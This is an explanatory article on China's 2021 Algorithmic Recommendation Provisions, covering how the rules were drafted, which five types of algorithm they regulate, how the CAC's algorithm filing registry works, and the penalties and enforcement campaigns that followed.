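# China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions: which algorithms they regulate and how the algorithm registry works

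## How the rules came to be written, up to December 2021

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定, "the Provisions") are Chinese rules on the algorithms that websites and apps use to decide what each user sees. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover five named types of algorithm, from personalized feeds to the software that assigns orders to couriers. Companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people must also file information about their algorithms in a national registry. The CAC had already used this criterion in a 2018 document. The Provisions were China's first detailed, binding rules on a common use of AI, although the text does not use the words "artificial intelligence".

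A recommendation algorithm predicts what a person will want to read, watch or buy, and puts the most likely items first. It uses records of past behavior, such as clicks and purchases, and facts about the user, such as age, region or type of phone. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, an article by a Chinese IT professional translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that an internet company holds thousands or tens of thousands of such "features" on an ordinary user. In the simplest models, each feature has a weight learned from past events, and an engineer can look at the weights to see why an item was recommended. Deep learning models pass the features through many layers of calculation. They often predict better, but even the engineers who use them may not know why they work.

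The CAC dates from 2014. Its central task has always been controlling online content, though it has since taken on cybersecurity and data policy. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as "one organization with two nameplates" because it sits inside the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has a government identity.

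The Provisions are a departmental rule, as listed in China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022). Such rules rank below the national legislature's statutes and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Under Article 2, any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence. The low rank also limits penalties. Rogier Creemers studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University. In *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), from Stanford's DigiChina project, he explained that since 1996 ministries could not fine a business more than 30,000 yuan (about $4,600) for breaking a ministry-level rule. He told Schoenmakers (2021), in *How China Wants to Tame Tech’s Use of Algorithms*, that Beijing very often starts with ministry rules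 and light penalties as a warning, then moves the same duties into legislation with much heavier penalties.

### News feeds without an editor

The earliest source of the Provisions was a dispute about who decides which news people see. Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance created in 2012, gave each reader a personalized stream of stories, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that the algorithm was meant only to match users with content that interested them, vulgar or not. He said Toutiao was not a media company and needed no editor-in-chief.

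The People's Daily, the Party's flagship newspaper, replied on 23 December. Without naming Toutiao, it wrote that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an era of algorithms. In September 2017 the newspaper's website ran three articles against recommendation algorithms on consecutive days. The articles blamed the algorithms for vulgar content, for shutting readers into an "information cocoon" and for harming creators' copyright, and the last one ended by calling for better regulation.

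Regulators acted before the new rules were written. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and over running a news platform without a permit. Two days later the company replaced its "Society" channel with one called "New Era", after a slogan of Xi Jinping's. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance product, a joke-sharing app. Zhang apologized publicly and promised to align his algorithms better with national values.

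In early 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a technical committee, which drafted a self-discipline pledge and technical requirements for recommendation systems. That December the CAC issued broad online content rules requiring platforms to use personalization to "actively present" approved material and to intervene manually in lists of trending topics. The Provisions later included both duties. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the internet matters that needed legal attention by 2025.

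All of these steps are on the public record, but Sheehan's account of the motive behind them is interpretation. He argues that the Party worried most about losing influence over which stories reach people, and less about vulgarity and deceptive medical advertising, though these were real problems on the apps. The final text kept the 2019 duties, which is good evidence for his view.

### Couriers and prices

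Another complaint concerned how algorithms treated food delivery workers. By 2020 some 6 million couriers worked in the industry, and two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders and set routes, delivery times and pay. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long report on riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet the software's deadlines. The report drew on years of work by Chinese labor sociologists and went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden onto the customer.

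In July 2021 the CAC, the market regulator and five other agencies told delivery platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC released its draft of the Provisions, which included a clause on workers. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry over it prompted the clause. He does not name them, but the order of events fits their account. Despite the sympathy for couriers, police often detained those who led strikes.

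Consumers had their own grievance, known as 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers". A platform estimates what each customer is willing to pay and quotes higher prices to those who will pay more. Paul Triolo, another analyst DigiChina consulted, mentioned repeat buyers and owners of expensive phones as typical victims. In a November 2020 survey by a newspaper research group, 73 percent of respondents opposed the practice, according to a Chinese legal commentary translated by CSIS. The commentary also lists earlier attempts to curb it, including a 2020 rule for online travel agencies and the February 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms. Sheehan mentions price discrimination as one of the changes that ended up in the Provisions, but he does not trace how. The CAC named the practice in its own explanation of the rules, which is stronger evidence of the connection.

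### The September 2021 guidance

While the draft was open for comment, nine Party and government bodies agreed on broader guidance. The signatories included the CAC, the Party's Central Propaganda Department and the ministries of education and public security. The guidance is dated 17 September 2021, and China Justice Observer's *China to Strengthen Governance of Algorithms* (2021) gives its release date as 29 September. According to DigiChina's translation, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), the guidance aims to build a system of algorithm governance in about three years. It calls for security assessments, a filing system whose scope regulators would still have to define, and faster work on algorithm regulations.

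The CAC had published its draft, including the filing system, before the guidance came out, so the guidance cannot have been the source of the Provisions. The guidance placed that draft inside a plan with wider backing, and all three agencies that later joined the CAC in issuing the Provisions had signed the guidance.

### From draft to final text

The CAC published the draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. It adopted the final version at an internal meeting on 16 November. The heads of the four agencies signed the order of 31 December, and the CAC announced the rules on 4 January 2022, as Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022) reported.

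How the CAC arrived at the draft is mostly not public. Sheehan reports that the CAC relies heavily on outside lawyers and engineers, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. He infers that its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law wrote the draft, since the bureau that receives public comments is often the one that wrote the text. He also learned that one expert had pointed the CAC to New York City's public directory of algorithms that city agencies use. He says this may have inspired the registry, but a Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had proposed one as early as 2016.

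The changes are easier to establish, because DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) and *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) contain the Chinese text and an English translation of each version.

| Point | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing agencies | CAC alone | CAC with the ministries of industry and information technology and of public security, and the market regulator |
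| Definition in Article 2 | Five types "and other such" algorithms that provide "information content" | Same five types; "information" |
| Deadline for first filing | 10 working days after the service starts | Unchanged |
| Deadline for updating a filing | 5 working days | 10 working days |
| "Discriminatory or biased user tags" | Banned | No mention |
| Removing repeats and spreading out similar items | Required | Encouraged |
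| Internal technology ethics review | No mention | Required |
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

The definition barely changed between the draft and the final version. The CAC replaced "information content" with "information", a broader term that arguably better suits a dispatch order to a courier. It seems to have been tidying the language rather than changing the scope, because the draft already listed dispatching algorithms and the CAC made the same substitution in several other articles. Both versions give a company ten working days from the start of the service to file, so it files after it has launched.

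Five articles are new. Article 30 lets anyone report violations to the authorities, and Article 34 makes the four agencies responsible for interpreting the Provisions. The other three place duties on companies. Article 13 requires a permit for online news services and bans algorithmically generated fake news. Article 19 requires companies to consider the needs of older users, including protection from online fraud. Article 15 forbids using algorithms to hamper other internet services or to engage in monopolistic or improper competition. Sheehan attributes Article 15 to the market regulator, China's main antitrust authority, and Graham Webster of DigiChina also thought it likely reflected that agency's role. Both inferred this from the list of signatories. The inference is plausible but too broad, because the CAC's own draft had already banned "improper competition" in the same sentence as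 "self-preferencing", the favoring of a platform's own products. The final text gave competition its own article and dropped self-preferencing.

The clause on couriers was also already in the draft, as Article 17, though Sheehan discusses it among the additions to the final version. In the final version, where it became Article 20, the four agencies added explicit mention of workers' rights to pay, rest and vacation.

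Deleting the ban on biased tags weakened the rules more clearly than any other change. A user tag is a label, such as "big spender", that a platform attaches to a person and uses to choose what to show them. The final Article 10 bars companies from building tags from keywords for illegal or harmful information, but it no longer mentions discrimination. The legal commentary that CSIS translated defends the cut on the grounds that "discriminatory" and "biased" were too broad and elastic, and that the narrower ban is more lenient and easier to apply. This is the commentator's explanation, not the CAC's. The draft also let a person who believed that an algorithm had seriously affected their interests demand an explanation and a remedy. The final text obliges the company to explain itself and bear liability "according to the law", but omits the right to demand improvements.

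### Official reasons and outside readings

The CAC justified the finished rules in nearly the same words as the September guidance. It said, as reported in Qilu Evening News' *不得利用算法实施影响网络舆论行为* (2022), that algorithmic discrimination, price discrimination and addictive designs had disturbed the normal order of communication, the market and society. It said they also challenged "ideological security", fairness and the rights of internet users. Discrimination comes first in that list, which is odd given what happened to the tag ban.

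Chinese commentators put more weight on values. Zheng Hao, an expert quoted in China Electronics News (2022), said the aim was to put algorithms into a regulatory "cage" and hold companies to mainstream values. The newspaper also quoted Su Hua, co-founder of the video app Kuaishou, who had said that an algorithm's values are those of the people behind it, the opposite of Zhang Yiming's position in 2016. A commentary that the CAC published in March 2022, translated in CSIS's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, made the more legal argument that rules must rely partly on ethics while technology is changing quickly and the law is still developing.

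Analysts abroad read the draft as both content control and consumer protection. Creemers saw it as the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to govern how platforms present and rank content, after years of deciding what they must remove or promote. He argued that selection matters more now that information is abundant. The official reference to ideological security supports his view. He doubted, though, that the rules would make it much easier for officials to get a story promoted, since they could already do so, often with a phone call. He told Schoenmakers that the rules added a clear legal process. He also saw institutional motives, since regulators stood to gain budgets, staff and prestige from a campaign against the platforms. Goh's Reuters report, *China swoops on algorithms in latest tech clampdown* (2021), likewise described the draft as the latest move in Beijing's crackdown on its internet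 sector.

Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focused more on whether the new duties could work. She asked how Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, could comply with a ban on algorithms that lead users into addiction when its own algorithm is designed to keep people watching. She had similar doubts about the right of users to edit their tags, because explicit tags explain only a small part of what Douyin shows them. How long someone watches each video counts at least as much, and Toner did not see how the company could display that concisely even if it wanted to.

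## What the Provisions define and require

The Provisions regulate an activity, regardless of the software a company uses to carry it out. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses algorithmic recommendation technology (算法推荐技术) to provide Internet information services (互联网信息服务) within the territory of the People's Republic of China (境内). The article defines using this technology as providing information to users (向用户提供信息) with five named types of algorithm "and other such" (等) algorithms.

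### The five types

The Provisions name the types of algorithm without defining them. The best guide to their meaning is the CAC's list of the first thirty algorithms that companies filed, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), which gives each one's type, product and purpose.

| Type | What the algorithm does | Examples from the August 2022 list |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and synthesis (生成合成类) | Creates or alters content | Kuaishou's tool for restyling users' photos and videos; speech-to-text in the office app DingTalk |
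| Personalized recommendation (个性化推送类, literally "personalized push") | Chooses items for a particular user | Douyin's feed, which uses clicks, viewing time, likes and comments |
| Ranking and selection (排序精选类) | Puts items in order | Weibo's trending topics; product rankings on the shopping site Tmall |
| Search and filtering (检索过滤类) | Finds what matches a query, or screens content out | 360 Search; Baidu's tool for detecting illegal posts |
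| Dispatching and decision-making (调度决策类) | Assigns tasks or estimates times | Meituan's matching of orders with couriers; Cainiao's forecasts of when parcels will arrive |

Only personalized recommendation, which accounts for 17 of the 30 entries, matches the everyday meaning of "recommendation". DingTalk's software, classed as generation and synthesis, turns voice messages into text and doesn't recommend anything. The search app Quark's notice to users, *夸克算法原理及数据处理情况说明*, also classes reading the text in a photo as generation and synthesis. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) gave more obvious examples of that type, such as content for games and virtual meetings.

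The five types of algorithm in Article 2 all help determine what appears on somebody's screen. Article 2 does not require them to use machine learning. A shop that sorts its goods by last month's sales is using a ranking algorithm in the legal sense, although its software learns and predicts nothing. An article by an IT professional, translated by CSIS, groups the five types on technical grounds, because the mainstream versions all use machine learning to predict something from past events. That may describe most current products.

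In the Provisions, the 等 after the five types more naturally means "and so on", as DigiChina translates it, although Chinese drafters sometimes use the word to end a complete list. On that reading, regulators could apply the Provisions to a sixth type without amending them. In practice, people tend to treat the five types as a complete list. Every entry in the August 2022 list has one of the five labels. In November 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, published a standard for platforms, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), which defines a "recommendation algorithm" as the same five types and drops the 等. But an association's standard cannot narrow a government rule, so relying on it would be risky for a company with an unusual algorithm.

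### Where the definition stops

The term "internet information service" comes from older State Council measures, which Article 1 cites as part of the legal basis for the Provisions. A local credit-rating standard, *浙闽赣皖四省边际城市互联网信息服务主体信用评价规范* (2024), quotes the definition, "a service that provides information to internet users over the internet." This covers almost any website or app but excludes software with no online users, so the Provisions do not apply to a program that schedules factory machines or a model that a company is still testing in-house.

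The Provisions also leave out people who write algorithms but do not run a service. Liu Tianlong, a graduate student of law in Chongqing, defends this choice in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), arguing that an algorithm cannot harm users until a provider turns it into a product, and that developer and provider are often the same company. The second argument was stronger in 2021, when the big platforms mostly built their own feeds, than it is for an app that runs on another company's model. The later rules on deep synthesis extended the filing requirement to companies that supply the technology.

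The phrase "to provide information to users" is harder to apply. Meituan's filing lists two apps for couriers as well as the one for customers, and the CAC accepted it, so dispatch orders evidently count as information even though couriers are not users in the way that news readers are. Baidu's filter for illegal posts suggests that withholding information counts too. An online lender that scores loan applicants is a more doubtful case. The term "decision-making" seems to cover it, but the lender is making a decision about the applicant and may provide no information beyond that decision.

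DigiChina describes the territory covered as "mainland" because national rules of this kind do not ordinarily apply in Hong Kong or Macau. Whether the Provisions apply depends on where a company uses the technology to provide the service, and the text does not mention the company's nationality or the location of its servers. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that filing applies to public AI services in China even when a foreign company developed them. Article 2 does not make clear whether the Provisions cover a foreign website that people in China can open but that has no business there.

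### Which services must file

Every service covered by Article 2 has duties concerning content and users' rights. Articles 24 and 27 also require algorithm filing and a security assessment, but only for services with "public opinion properties" (舆论属性) or "social mobilization capabilities" (社会动员能力). In its March 2022 commentary on the Provisions, translated by CSIS, the CAC justified these extra duties by citing the risk such services pose to national security. A shop that ranks goods by sales may therefore have to tell its customers about the ranking without having to file the algorithm.

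Officials sometimes conflate these two levels. In its filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou city government tells every company that uses algorithmic recommendation to file, but a comment attached to the same document quotes Article 24, which requires only some of them to do so.

The Provisions do not explain either half of the filing criterion. As Liu points out, companies have to rely on the security assessment rules that the CAC issued in November 2018. *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Creemers, 2018) translates them. The rules list blogs and microblogs, forums, chat rooms and group chats, short video and live streaming, public accounts, services for sharing information, and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app). They also cover similar functions added to other kinds of service, such as a discussion forum opened by a shop.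 A catch-all clause adds any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can "incite the public to engage in specific activities". The Chinese verb translated as "incite", 发动, is closer to "mobilize" and does not necessarily imply wrongdoing.

The catch-all is nearly circular, since a service has public opinion properties if the public can voice opinions on it, and mobilization capabilities if it can mobilize the public. "Specific activities" could mean a protest or a shopping festival, and there is no minimum number of users. The purpose of the 2018 rules is a better guide than their wording. When they came out, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argued that "security" meant the Party's political security, not users' safety. The assessment supports this reading, because companies have to examine how they verify users' real identities,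 what records they keep of users' posts, and how they guard against "losing control over social mobilization".

All the companies on the August 2022 list had filed under the criterion, so the list helps show how it is applied. Weibo and Douyin clearly fit it. It is much harder to see how an algorithm that estimates when a parcel will arrive could sway opinion or mobilize people, and the list doesn't include reasons. The CAC may have read the criterion very broadly or judged each app as a whole. Some companies may have filed just to be safe.

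The criterion in Article 24 is unclear partly because, in Chinese, it could describe either the service or the company that provides it. Article 23 applies the same words to the service, which supports DigiChina's translation, but neither article makes clear whether a "service" is a whole app or a single function. Pi and colleagues conclude that in practice the filing requirement applies to all public-facing AI services, which would mean the criterion excludes very little.

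The two duties also differ in timing. Under the 2018 rules, a company must submit its security assessment report before it launches a covered service or adds a covered function, whereas algorithm filing is due after launch. The company may carry out the assessment itself. Officials then review the report on paper and can order a new assessment or inspect the company, but the rules do not require the company to wait for their approval, so neither duty, as written, amounts to a license.

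### Grading, and the absence of a compute threshold

Article 23 tells the CAC and its partner agencies to sort providers by grade and category (分级分类). It gives five factors:

- the service's public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities
- the category of content
- the number of users
- the importance of the data that the algorithm handles
- how far the service interferes with users' behavior

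The article sets no grades, numbers or weights. Its test for filing is also one of several factors in grading. Sorting by category has gone further than sorting by grade. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC has separate self-assessment templates for different kinds of algorithm, including one for search and another for content filtering. Liu complained in 2025 that the filing materials still made no finer distinctions by level of risk.

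Neither Article 2 nor Article 23 uses training computation or model capability as a criterion. Current EU and Californian laws on advanced AI start from these criteria and place duties on model developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A feed with hundreds of millions of users could be a central concern of the Provisions even if it fell below both thresholds. The Provisions do not cover a very capable model that nobody offers to users. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan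 and Du, 2022) identifies the Digital Services Act, which requires transparency and audits for recommendation algorithms, as the closer European parallel.

### A worked example

Under the Provisions, the feed in a short-video app that also delivers meals counts as personalized recommendation, the trending list as ranking and selection, and courier dispatch as dispatching and decision-making. A face-swap filter in the app counts as generation and synthesis, and it now also comes under the separate rules on deep synthesis.

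The search box counts as search and filtering, although it may overlap with personalized recommendation if the results depend on a user's history. *UC浏览器算法原理及数据处理情况说明*, the UC Browser notice to users, names all five types in one product and lists this kind of search engine simply as a search algorithm. All five functions of the imaginary app provide information to users, so they all fall within Article 2.

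The 2018 list names short video, so the company certainly has to file something. The feed, the trending list and the search box fit the filing criterion most clearly, because they all affect which opinions spread. The face-swapping filter is less clear. Someone who swaps faces for private amusement is neither expressing an opinion nor mobilizing anyone, but users of this app can publish the result to a large audience. The dispatch algorithm has the weakest connection to the criterion, since it carries no opinions and directs couriers, who are hardly "the public".

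The company must file all five algorithms if the criterion applies to the app as a whole, but it has a good argument for leaving out dispatch if the criterion applies to each function. A cautious lawyer would still advise filing dispatch, because the August 2022 list includes the dispatch algorithms of both Meituan and Ele.me. Companies file by algorithm, not by app. Kuaishou, a real short-video app, filed its synthesis tool separately from its feed, and ByteDance's one entry for its recommendation algorithm covers Douyin, Toutiao and Xigua Video.

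### The main duties

Most of the duties concern content. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a stock phrase for uplifting material the Party approves of. Article 9 requires them to keep databases for recognizing illegal and harmful information, stop illegal posts from spreading and report them. They must also label unmarked synthetic content before passing it on. Article 11 keeps the 2019 duty to promote approved material and names places to do so, including home pages, trending lists and pop-ups.

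Platforms must intervene in some ways, but Article 14 forbids them to manipulate trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion. The August 2022 list includes an example of permitted intervention, in which Tencent's news app selects "quality" stories and orders them using "intervention strategies".

Articles 16 and 17 require providers to tell users clearly about the recommendation service and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. Providers must also offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or a convenient off switch, and let users delete the tags attached to them. The IT professional whom CSIS translated found the switch in several major apps in 2022, but only after a fair amount of searching, and suggested that apps ask users for permission first, as European privacy law requires for cookies.

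Because the definition is broad, Article 17, read literally, entitles a courier to switch off dispatch, which would leave the courier with no work. Practitioners read it more narrowly. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), describes the duty as providing an option to turn off personalized recommendation.

Article 18 requires providers to offer versions of their services suited to minors and to give minors easy access to beneficial information. Providers may not push content that could lead minors to copy dangerous acts or pick up bad habits, or use algorithms to get minors addicted. The article sets no limit on screen time, though Han Kun's lawyers list limits on content and hours of use among the duties that follow from it.

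Article 20, the clause prompted by the couriers, covers anyone who receives jobs through an app. It requires platforms to respect workers' rights and to "establish and perfect" the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, working hours and rewards. It sets no maximum working day or minimum delivery time, so a courier would have to look for those limits in labor law or other official guidance.

Article 21 forbids "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits. It does not ban personalized prices outright or explain when a difference becomes unreasonable. A discount for new customers might be allowed, but a higher fare for a loyal customer probably would not be. The Internet Society of China's 2025 standard, which Alibaba, Meituan and Kuaishou helped to draft, recommends that platforms survey samples of users to check for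 unfair differences in treatment, for example in the coupons they receive.

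## The algorithm registry and enforcement on platforms since 2022

The CAC opened its online filing system on 1 March 2022, the day the Provisions took effect, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. Companies whose services meet the filing criterion use the system to submit their name, the form of the service, and the algorithm's type and field of application. They also attach a self-assessment report and the text they propose to publish. The Guangzhou filing guide also lists a written undertaking and an account of how the company meets its responsibilities for algorithm security.

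### From launch to filing number

Articles 24 and 25, in DigiChina's translation, set a deadline for each step.

| Event | What must follow | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A company starts a service that meets the criterion | The company files | 10 working days |
| The CAC or its provincial office receives complete materials | The office accepts the filing, issues a number and publishes the filing | 30 working days |
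| The office receives incomplete materials | The office refuses the filing and explains why | 30 working days |
| Filed information changes | The company updates the filing | 10 working days |
| The service ends | The company cancels the filing | 20 working days |

Article 26 then requires the company to display the number clearly on its website or app, with a link to the published information. The video platform iQiyi does this in a public notice about its filings. iQiyi explains beside its recommendation algorithm's number that a model predicts what a user is likely to click on, and that filters, diversity controls and "manual rules" adjust the results, but it does not explain the manual rules.

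In the filing numbers on the August 2022 list, the first six digits match the official code for the company's district, and the next eight are the same for every algorithm from one company. The fifteenth digit, from 1 to 5, indicates the type of algorithm, in the order Article 2 lists them. Kuaishou's synthesis tool has a 1 there, and its video feed has a 2. The last six digits are two for the year and a four-digit ending.

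Companies register their algorithms after launch. A company that took all ten working days to file and then waited the full thirty for a decision would operate for forty working days, about eight weeks, without a registration number and without breaking any rule. Incomplete paperwork is the only ground for refusal in Article 25. Officials do not have to find the algorithm safe or fair before they accept the filing, and the article does not order a company to suspend its service if they refuse the filing.

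The word "complete" does leave officials some room, since they could treat a thin self-assessment as a missing one and keep sending it back. The Internet Society of China's 2025 standard calls for platforms to update their public descriptions after a major change to an algorithm, once they have gone through the regulator's "filing and approval" (备案审批). The Provisions do not mention approval, but large platforms helped write the standard, so the phrase may reflect how companies experience filing. Liu reports that Chinese lawyers still dispute the legal nature of filing, and argues for treating it as a factual act, which would make it closer to a record than a permission.

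### The first thirty algorithms

The CAC published its first list on 12 August 2022, more than five months after the system opened. The 30 algorithms came from 24 companies, several of them subsidiaries of the same group. Feng, in *China’s internet watchdog receives app algorithm information from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance*, attributed six entries to Alibaba, three to Baidu, two to Tencent and one to ByteDance. The list had 17 algorithms for personalized recommendation, four for ranking, four for search and filtering, three for dispatching and two for generation and synthesis.

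*So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have*, a post on the technology blog Interconnected, pointed out that some large companies were missing from the list, including the ride-hailing company Didi, the shopping platforms JD.com and Pinduoduo, and the video site Bilibili. All of them had close counterparts on the list. Kuaishou had filed its visual effects, but ByteDance had not filed the similar effects in Douyin. The post took this as a sign that the two companies had different attitudes toward the regulator. That is possible, but the list contains only filings that the CAC had accepted, so a missing company may have been waiting for its filing number.

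The list gives the purpose of Weibo's trending-search algorithm as ranking popular content, using data on what users search for, discuss and spread. The registry also has a one-page public entry for each algorithm, with six short answers. Sheehan and Du found that Weibo's entry amounts to a formula:

trending score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

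They remarked that an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula. It leaves out how Weibo sets the coefficient, how quickly old searches stop counting and whether Weibo discounts searches by fake accounts. The coefficient can change which topic ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, a topic that scores 50, 30 and 20 on the three measures, with a coefficient of 1.2, totals 120. A topic that scores 40, 30 and 20, with a coefficient of 1.5, totals 135 and ranks above it.

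The formula has no term for human intervention either, although Article 11 requires platforms to promote approved material in trending lists. A user who suspected Weibo of suppressing a topic could not use the formula to check. The public can still learn from the entry that Weibo has filed a ranking algorithm and roughly what goes into it, which is more than many users would have known before.

### Later lists

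The registry had grown to 223 algorithms by January 2023, with as many as 13 from a single company (Han Kun, 2023). Most of the products using them were well-known websites, apps and mini-apps, and all the major internet companies had filed. The total includes the first batch, so it covers all five types of algorithm.

The CAC published another list, of 39 algorithms, in April 2023, the latest in Digital Policy Alert's timeline. iQiyi's notice labels it the fourth attachment to the CAC's announcement. If Han Kun's figure of 223 is the sum of the three earlier lists, the total had reached about 262 by that April, minus any cancellations. That figure is too old to estimate the total for late 2026, and it should not be combined with the later counts for deep synthesis, which the CAC publishes separately.

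### What the regulator sees

Early reports did not establish how much the CAC had obtained. Interconnected wrote that the regulator had "gained access to the algorithms", and reasoned that the regulator effectively had TikTok's too, because ByteDance shares technology between its apps. Taipei Times (2022) was more cautious, reporting that the public list contained no code and that outsiders did not know how much of their software the companies had shown officials in private.

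In December 2022 Sheehan and Du learned more about what companies file by studying the text and form screenshots in a user manual that anyone could download from the registry's landing page. On the form for "Detailed Algorithm Attribute Information", a company must name every open-source and self-built dataset it used to train the model and give the source of each. It must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another form it uploads its security self-assessment as a PDF. The public entries include none of this information.

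The manual also mentions sections called "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" but does not show them. Sheehan and Du saw no sign that companies hand over source code or give officials direct access to their systems, and wrote that further reporting supported this. Their evidence contradicts Interconnected's reading, at least for ordinary filings.

Screenshots of blank forms show what the CAC asks, but not how companies answer. A company might describe a dataset only as "user behavior logs" or give a full account of whose behavior it recorded and when, and its self-assessment could be two pages or two hundred. The manual also doesn't show whether anyone at the CAC checks the answers, or what officials request by phone or in meetings. It dates from the registry's first year, and the CAC may have changed the forms since.

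Article 28 of the Provisions gives officials another way to get technical information. It lets regulators carry out their own security assessments and requires companies to provide the "necessary" technical and data support. The article does not mention source code, but a regulator could argue that a serious investigation requires it, so officials may see code even though the filing does not include it. Article 29 requires the people who take part in these assessments to keep trade secrets confidential.

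It is unclear whether the CAC can make use of the information it receives. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with "a mix of metaphors and simplified language". This is weak evidence about the whole agency, because it concerns one meeting and engineers everywhere simplify their explanations for lawyers. A more serious difficulty is that deep learning models are opaque, and a list of training datasets does not solve this.

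Sheehan and Du answer that a regulator has to start somewhere. They argue that before the registry, Chinese officials did not know what information they lacked. With a basic inventory of influential algorithms, the CAC can see where it knows little and has a structure for demanding more. They compare this with China's early internet controls, which outsiders often dismissed as futile until the government learned enough to tighten them. The argument is plausible, and a little later evidence supports it. Under the Internet Society's standard, platforms are to give inspectors their filing materials on request. This suggests that the filings have a use after the CAC issues a number, though not that inspectors learn much from them.

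The public has gained less from the registry. Sheehan and Du compare the filings with model cards, the short documents that some AI developers publish about a model's purpose, performance and limits. Model cards often compare how well a model works for different demographic groups, and their readers include non-experts. The registry focuses on security, and the public sees a less complete version than the government does, so citizens cannot use it to judge bias for themselves. Liu, writing within the Chinese legal debate, also criticizes the lack of a proper disclosure mechanism.

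### Penalties

A company that fails to file, files late or does not display its filing number faces penalties under Article 31. Officials first issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correction. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they order it to temporarily stop updating information and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000 at 2021 exchange rates). The fine is trivial for a large platform, but a news or video feed that could not add new content would quickly lose users. Article 31 also covers several other duties, including the bans on addictive models and manipulated trending lists. If another law or administrative regulation sets its own penalty, that penalty applies instead.

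Under Article 33, officials cancel a company's filing and issue a warning or public criticism if the company conceals relevant facts or submits false materials. In serious cases, they impose the same suspension and fine. Officials also cancel a filing if the company ends its service without cancelling its own filing, or if the authorities close its website or revoke its business license for grave violations. Article 33 does not expressly require a company to shut down once it loses its filing, but a company that kept operating would presumably breach the duty to file.

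Article 32 covers violations of the duties toward couriers and consumers, as well as the rules on protecting minors and older people, fair competition and companies' own security assessments. It sets no fine for these violations, so officials have to rely on whatever other laws and rules apply. Meituan, for example, must protect its couriers' rest, but the Provisions set no fine for failing to do so. This helps explain why regulators have pursued these subjects through campaigns and negotiated promises.

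### The campaign of 2024 and the negative list

The four agencies that issued the Provisions announced a campaign on the "typical problems" of platform algorithms on 12 November 2024 and ran it until 14 February 2025. Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao, in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, lists its five targets:

- repetitive feeds that create information cocoons
- manipulation of trending lists
- harm to gig workers in pursuit of profit
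- price discrimination
- a lack of socially beneficial algorithm services, to the detriment of users' rights

Most of these matched duties that platforms already had. The campaign added a checklist for companies to inspect and correct themselves. On information cocoons, for example, the checklist covered how users choose their interests, how the platform manages tags, whether its measures against addiction work and how it protects personal information. Here the campaign went further than the Provisions, since Article 12 only encourages platforms to spread out similar items.

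In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of practices to avoid for platforms in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing. It called the companies to a meeting on 3 February and demanded that they start applying the list, as Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026) reported. Representatives of 19 major platforms attended, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). Local regulators then had platforms inspect themselves and make corrections.

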